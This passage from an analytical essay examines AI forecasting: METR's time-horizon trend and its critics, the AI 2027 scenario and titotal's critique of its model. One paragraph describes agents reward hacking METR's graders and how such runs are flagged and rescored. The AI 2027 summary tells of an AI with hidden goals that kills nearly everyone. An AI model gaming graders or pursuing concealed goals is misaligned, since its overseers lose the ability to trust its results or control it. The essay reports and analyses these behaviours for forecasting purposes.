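Most of the successes so far concern what AI systems can do on well-defined tasks. There is far less evidence on whether the same forecasters can predict unemployment, economic growth or disaster. One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who were more accurate on short-range questions held any particular view of long-range risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes, including those caused by AI, were all close to zero, so knowing who best forecast the Olympiad can't settle the argument about extinction.

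Older records don't provide the missing evidence. The blog Cold Takes describes a long search for systematic evidence on how accurate past futurists were. The search mainly found that their record is hard to judge, because graders have to interpret vague predictions when they already know what happened.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 divided by 0.91). Other questions due that year cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output from software and information services. These are closer to what the public worries about,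 and they will give forecasters some of their first graded results on AI's effects on society.

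## When can a trend in AI progress be extended?

The simple trend rule did well in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to take trend lines seriously. But AI forecasters extend trends in quantities that double every few months, and at that rate a modest error in the slope can shift a forecast by years. METR's time horizon is the best case to examine because forecasters rely on it heavily and critics have studied it in detail.

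### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new test, and that scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a skilled human.

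METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade. They take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

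Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

odds of success = (H₅₀ / t)^k,

where t is the human time, H₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H₅₀, the odds are even. At the 80% horizon they are four to one.

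Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply that k is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by only about a third. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish tasks several times faster than the humans.

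METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026 METR estimated it at 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

### From twelve hours to a working year

To estimate when a model will have a horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, we can start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and count the doublings needed. A working month is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

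| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 | 13 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 26 months |

The gap between the two lines grows by 107 days with each doubling, so forecasting twice as many doublings ahead doubles the gap.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the faster rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month in April 2027 if the true figure is 5.3 hours, and would have reached it in June 2026 if it is 60.6 hours.

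METR's estimate for a newer model doesn't show which rate is right. METR estimated a time horizon of about 17.4 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The faster line predicted about 19 hours for that date and the slower one about 15, both well within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

### How good are the measurements?

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can't do, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, as Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

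Uncertainty about the latest value affects the long trend much less than the recent one. The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is more than ten doublings. Even if the last value is wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time changes by only about a tenth. But from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at 40 minutes, to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled just over four times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months. That doubling time becomes 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, and 2.2 months if it is at the top. METR reduces this effect by fitting its line through many models, but anyone who relies on the recent trend is still relying heavily on the noisiest points.

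The obvious remedy is longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer in METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But timing somebody on a task that lasts months is expensive, so METR will probably have to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer.

The human completion times are already a weak point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". This problem affects the level of the trend line more than its slope. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be unchanged.

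In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

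ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human completion times for long tasks would be too short, which would compress the top of the scale and make METR's doubling time too long. Correcting this bias would shorten the doubling time, so it wouldn't support the sceptics' case.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more basic complaint in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the care that went into the tasks but argue that human time is an odd measure of difficulty. METR can reply that the measure works. It reported in the post accompanying the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

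The time a task takes humans doesn't predict its difficulty for AI equally well at all lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

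Fithian's result makes some past progress look less impressive. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in early 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so models crossed the flat stretch between those dates. But his result can't explain away the very fast growth since o1, because that growth happened above 30 minutes, where he found the relation close to a straight line.

### Half the time isn't good enough

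Marcus and Davis also object to the 50% bar, and few people would employ a programmer who fails half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. It also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If so, under a stricter bar models reach a given horizon later, but the horizon grows at the same rate. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 5.6 times its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. Someone who insists on 80% therefore has to wait seven months longer at the fast rate, or sixteen at the slow one.

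The two horizons haven't always grown at the same rate, though. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter suspects noise in the 50% figures, and another says some METR staff do too.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR published its result for Mythos, Benjamin Todd estimated from other scores that the model should reach an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. That would be six months of progress in two months, and he called the result a key thing to watch. METR's central estimate was about half that figure. Its interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours includes Todd's estimate, but on this measure the case for a further acceleration in spring 2026 was weak.

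The results also depend on how METR scores cheating. AI agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspect runs, which people then review and rescore.

Because success falls off so slowly with task length, the scoring rule can change the measured horizon a great deal. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of ten-hour tasks and cheats on another 20% to pass. Its odds of success at ten hours are 3 to 2 if cheating counts as success and 2 to 3 if it counts as failure. With k at 0.6, the horizon is about 20 hours under the first rule and about 5 under the second. Using the same rule throughout keeps the trend comparable over time only if models cheat at a steady rate. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, but it underrates a model that could have solved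 the task honestly, so reporting both figures would help.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most important objection for forecasts is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer grades the result, the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The human testers also start each task with little context, like a new hire, while an experienced employee may do the same job far faster. A separate study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests.

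Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the companies' own work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Forecasters can answer that a constant gap only causes a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at the fast rate. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels. But this answer holds only if performance improves as fast on real tasks as on benchmarks, and Naam says the gap at OpenAI is widening.

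OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into the odds formula gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling in about five months. This estimate is crude, and staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, but the growth it shows is slower than METR's recent trend and faster than its long one. The objection about tidy tasks is therefore a reason to lower the starting point a lot and perhaps the slope a little, but not to conclude that there is no growth.

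Nobody has a comparable trend line for judgement. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models did much worse on these than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

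### Which period, and which measure?

A forecaster who chooses a trend's start date after seeing the data can largely determine the result. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Five months later, with new models and a revised set of tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, a large enough change to make extending the trend for five years risky.

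The best argument for a 2024 start date is that a second measure, the Capabilities Index published by the research group Epoch AI, also began rising faster in early 2024. The index combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch estimates that the index has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points.

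These figures are much closer to METR's fast trend than to its slow one, but they don't independently confirm it, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured. Epoch AI also cautions that the three metrics on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to improve. Although it had little early data for WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, it found no acceleration there, so the speed-up may be real but limited to some kinds of task.

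Whether a model looks like an acceleration can depend on which models it is compared with, as Mythos shows. Todd noted that Mythos was on trend on estimates of Epoch's index but represented six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version, and guessed that the two indices weight different skills. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion only made it possible to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. So the same score was faster than Anthropic's earlier trend but normal for the industry, as expected when a company has been behind. The 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 that METR later measured inside Anthropic, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), may likewise not apply to the whole industry.

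Epoch's index rises in a nearly straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially, although both describe the same models. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better. If he's right, "AI is improving exponentially" describes the chosen scale, and shouldn't by itself alarm or reassure anyone. A forecaster can still estimate when models will manage month-long tasks, because that requires only a line that has stayed straight on some scale and a reason to expect it to continue.

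### Three curves through the same points

Exponential, S-shaped and superexponential curves can look almost identical early on. On an S-curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at horizon H is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − H/K). If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, no model ever reaches a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), yet growth at 12 hours is still at 98.8% of its initial rate. That slowdown is too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

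METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. Those are good reasons not to fit one, but a ceiling may still exist that the data can't locate.

Superexponential growth is just as hard to see at first. Suppose the first doubling after Opus 4.6 takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month in late November 2026 instead of January 2027, a difference of six weeks. It reaches a working year in June 2027 instead of November. All the doublings together take 890 days (89 + 80.1 + 72.1 + …), so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028. No real system can do that, but when a forecast uses such a curve, as *AI 2027* did, much of its drama comes from that choice. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the models up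 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

The case for a superexponential therefore depends on an argument about skills. Todd reports a common view that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks, it should manage several months too. One of his readers objects that handling multi-week tasks well doesn't make a junior programmer ready to direct a project lasting years. The objection is good because long projects involve different work, such as deciding what to build. But it doesn't rule out a milder version of the argument, in which each doubling gets somewhat easier.

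### What causes add to a line

Many curves can fit the same data points, so a forecaster has to ask what has caused the growth. One cause is computing power. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the horizon did before 2024. The post argues that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If so, a trend that depends on spending should slow when the money runs short, even though the earlier data wouldn't show the slowdown coming.

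Since 2024 developers have also put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could scale this up very quickly while it was a small part of the training budget, but they can't once it is a large part. For that reason the post's best guess, early in 2026, was a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. Even if the faster growth is temporary, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doublings every seven months.

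Progress also depends on data. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure, and these are plentiful in programming and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction. This difference fits the areas where Epoch found acceleration and those where METR found models still weak. It is a better reason to limit the fast trend to checkable work than the general objection that tests are artificial.

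Growth could also continue after spending slows if AI makes its developers more productive. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI was making researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive but overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on this effect becoming much larger.

### Does caution favour the trend?

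Cautious people once had a good reason to ignore AI timelines. The best-known quantitative forecast of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain, and its date depended on which biological comparison one preferred. Some forecasters have now measured trends in what AI can do and in what people pay for it. They argue that it is now more cautious to expect these trends to continue, and that anyone who predicts they will soon stop needs to explain why.

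The view that little will change is also a forecast, and it has done badly on AI. Even people who extend trends have underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks that OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they found that Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, though it was near the limit of what their tests could measure.

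Yet every fast trend stops eventually. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, a rate that would make it larger than the world economy within a few years. Its growth therefore has to slow, but that doesn't mean it will stop tomorrow. Extending the trend gives decent forecasts for a while, then terrible ones once growth slows.

The cautious assumption is that the trend will continue over a short distance, for the kind of task that METR measured. A working month is less than six times as long as the longest task in METR's collection in spring 2026, and someone who thinks no model will reach it by early 2028 should be able to say what will break the trend. A working year is nearly seventy times as long as that task. AGI isn't on the chart, because it also requires the judgement and messy work that the tasks leave out, so a forecaster who extends the line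 to AGI needs a separate argument for that step.

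## What did critics find in the AI 2027 model?

*AI 2027* extends METR's line far beyond any task that METR has measured, to superhuman AI and then to human extinction. Kokotajlo's group published it in April 2025 as a story, with a small computer model that estimates when AI could take over the programming at a leading AI company. The story made the forecast famous, but the most detailed criticism is about the model.

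In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has almost automated its programming by early 2027. China steals its AI, which tightens the race with the United States, and within about a year AI goes from automating code to superintelligence. Then OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. If OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and if it slows down, things end well, but only with a lot of luck.

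### Where the date came from

The team chose 2027 before it built the model. Eli Lifland, who worked on the project full time, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He knew of no benchmark that he expected to last beyond 2027.

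By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031 for AGI. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027, which was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

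*My AI predictions for 2027* took the date more literally. Its writer imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right, and was told that the team also expected AGI to take longer than that.

A story can't show a spread of dates, and picking the most likely event at every step doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it, even though it has about an even chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events.

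### How the model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company can run as 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

AI 2027's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Both assumed the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-term doubling time of seven months and faster recent ones. They added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, then shortened the total because they expected AI to help increasingly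 with AI research.

The program draws each uncertain number at random from a range and repeats the calculation many times. With this method, Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians were both 2027. The second method, which they preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on those tasks, then adds separate delays for skills that the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics, they settled on medians of 2030 and 2028, respectively.

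### Infinity in 45 months

The most detailed critique was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the blogger and computational physicist titotal. He mainly criticised the shape of the model's curve for growth in time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that this growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They gave nearly all the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

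If the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, the first n doublings take

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r.

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/r. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Lifland and Jurkovic's documentation confirms the central values as T = 4.5 months and r = 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

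H(t) = H₀ · (1 − rt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − r)),

or, with these values, 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). For 2030 the formula gives a complex number, which means nothing as a length of time. The program never gets that far, because it stops once the horizon reaches the level that a superhuman coder needs.

The choice of curve matters a lot. The table starts in March 2025, uses a 2,000-hour working year, and leaves out the help from AI and the months added for cost and speed.

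| Horizon needed at 80% success | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (250 hours, Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours, Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | December 2028 |

Lifland's required time horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference moves the predicted date by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight if each doubling is faster than the last. Faster doublings also make the starting point matter little. A Reddit user whom titotal credits reran the program with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

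This result is damning for the superexponential curve, since an AI that can do nothing useful shouldn't be less than four years from doing everything. It is less damning for the whole forecast, because the median in the same run moved to 2035, a shift that the peak alone doesn't show. The median moved because the exponential half of the simulations needed about 36 extra doublings, or some 13 years.

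The curve is very sensitive to r, but the original program fixed r at 10% in every superexponential run. At 5% the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, and at 15% in September 2027. The team added uncertainty about r in its next version.

### Do long tasks get easier?

Because so much depends on the shape of the growth curve, titotal wanted strong evidence for it and found very little. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. But if companies took longer to release earlier models, the real progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest, which makes superexponential growth less likely. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

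A better argument is that long tasks require few new skills. Under the 10% rule, AI should take nearly 40% less time to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this, especially for language models, which learn from examples. There are plenty of tutorials for short jobs, he says, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

Lifland gave a further argument to AXRP in August 2026. AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length, he thinks, and at that point its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. He finds a sudden jump less plausible than a gradual speed-up, and now gives superexponential growth about 90%. (His current model measures the speed-up against computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time.)

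Even if Lifland is right about the end point, his argument doesn't establish when the speed-up starts or how strong it is. Growth could stay exponential for ten years and only then become faster than exponential. Lifland set the strength mostly by his own sense of how much harder various steps are, and he called the difficulty of setting it one of the method's two biggest limitations.

There is some sign that AI is getting better at long tasks when a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take humans years or decades, if they are easy to check and need few new ideas. It also predicted that AI would reach 90% success only on tasks that take humans hours or days. Such a gap between the task lengths at 50% and 90% success would make a large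 difference to Lifland and Jurkovic's model, which requires 80% success.

### Where the text and the code disagreed

titotal also compared the documentation with the program. For the second method, the team had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The program never used this result. It took the dates from ranges that the forecasters had set by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell in 2025, earlier than the curve's whole 80% range.

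Lifland answered that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out. That's reasonable, because titotal's own unrestricted fit put the ceiling close to AI's existing scores, even though people were scoring much higher. But readers should be able to tell which numbers come from data and which from judgement. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table, though he still thought the write-up was misleading.

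A graph on the *AI 2027* website also drew criticism. It showed a curve rising steeply through METR's data. The caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also gave the latest AI model a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models. No version of the forecasting program had produced the curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo nevertheless compared new results with it in public, as weak evidence for the forecast. After titotal complained, Lifland checked the graph against real runs of the program and agreed that it wasn't representative.

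The worst error was in how the program handled AI's help with research. Suppose that AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. When progress is a fraction x of the way there, the program used

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ,

while the team had meant to use

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ.

At the halfway point, the first formula gives 3.06 and the second gives 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had changed their model's median by about nine months.

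titotal had noticed a symptom of it six months earlier. He ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic believed that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The intended formula can't produce this, because it never falls below 1 however far back it goes, while the one in the program falls towards zero. titotal blamed an unjustified equation rather than a coding mistake, but checking the model against the past was the right test, and the team could have run it before publication.

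### Six futures from eleven points

METR's graph had eleven data points at the time, and titotal showed that very different forecasts fit them. He fitted the superexponential curve to the data, then a second curve that also speeds up but never reaches infinity. Both have three adjustable numbers and fit about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

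He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, and read off when each would meet the two requirements for a superhuman coder, but he didn't endorse any of them.

| titotal's curve | Story behind it | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
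| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth slowly speeds up, as in the full data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR | The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Later measurements have ruled out some of the curves. The top two predicted a horizon of 250 hours by mid-2026, but METR's estimate for Mythos that spring was 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7. The slow METR line predicted slightly less than an hour, which was too low. The "new normal" prediction of about 3.3 hours was close to the estimate. These figures do not rule out a plateau at ten hours.

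A year of new data hardly helps to settle the original dispute over whether the doubling time is shrinking or constant. With Lifland and Jurkovic's central values and no speedup from AI, a shrinking doubling time gives a time horizon of 2.4 hours for April 2026, and a constant one gives 1.9 hours. Both are well within the interval around METR's measurement.

### The reply

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland admitted several errors and poor explanations, promised to correct most of them, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he denied that the critique overturned the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The revised models still put the probability at roughly 25–40%. He said it would fall considerably without any superexponential growth, but would stay above 10% if the team's other assumptions were right.

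He also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that everybody who plans for the future relies on some guess about AI and most people never write theirs down. He called the model the "least bad" one available and invited others to build a better one. Because the team had published its assumptions and code, titotal could find mistakes that would have stayed hidden if the team had relied on an unwritten guess.

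The critic titotal complained that people saw AI 2027's graphs and assumed that data had produced the forecast, when the most important numbers came from intuition. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gave no prominent warning of this when it was posted in April 2025. In December the team added one, which says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Much of the critique would have been unnecessary if that warning had been at the top from the beginning.

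titotal offered no forecast of his own and advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. That is sensible where such plans exist.

### Later, then sooner

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI along the way. The bug was in the part of the old model that estimated this help.

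Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

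The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the misleading graph on the website. The model was therefore accurate on this measure, but most people saw the graph, which overestimated the growth.

The overall figure is hard to interpret because it averages different things. How much AI speeds up AI research matters more to an intelligence explosion than revenue or benchmark scores do, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speed-up was behind the scenario's schedule. They had also lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, so by the end of that year it had only reached about the level they had originally estimated for the start.

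During 2026 the dates came closer again.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding: 2029 | Full automation of coding: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 |
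| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ. Lifland's last two dates come from a statement that thezvi quotes. The dates moved so much that no single one deserved much confidence.

In August, Lifland and colleagues also conceded much of titotal's central point. They wrote that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the growth in the time horizon should be, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

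### Right for the wrong reasons?

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* depicts AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic's model treats software as half of AI progress, so that speedup would make overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. The team now infers that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast.

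The lead is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, counting only the estimated 80% of the gain that comes from AI gives about 1.24 times, roughly what the scenario had for the beginning of the year. In that case, real progress is still behind the *AI 2027* timeline.

If the central estimate is right, the story has been closer on this point than the more careful model that replaced it, which gave so large a speed-up a very low probability. The story came mostly from Kokotajlo's judgement, so this would count in favour of that judgement. It would also support titotal's warning that a more complicated model isn't necessarily better, although titotal was criticising forecasts for being too confident in fast progress, and this model would have erred towards slow progress.

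Many readers came away from titotal's critique suspecting that superhuman AI researchers in 2027 were never a serious possibility, though titotal didn't claim this. Events have weakened that suspicion. They haven't shown that the superexponential curve was right, because the November forecast hardly depends on it. Several of the forecast's methods don't use time horizons. One extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising experiments, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends staff's own reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The team also kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027.

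The errors in the graph, the unused curve fit and the bug are flaws whatever happens in 2027. The 2025 model could give the right date despite its flaws, or the wrong date even if some of its assumptions were good. The November forecast has a similar problem, since the team investigated why its latest model's predictions had been so far off but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The forecast "likely in 2027" is at least much easier to prove wrong than Lifland's 80% range for the simpler method in April 2025. That range ran from 2025 to 2039, so hardly any early outcome could have counted against it. The 2027 forecast will look wrong by January 2028 if the predicted system does not exist, unless somebody has deliberately slowed development.

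## Can a probability of catastrophe be justified?

A probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is much harder to check than a predicted date, and some critics think governments should ignore such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

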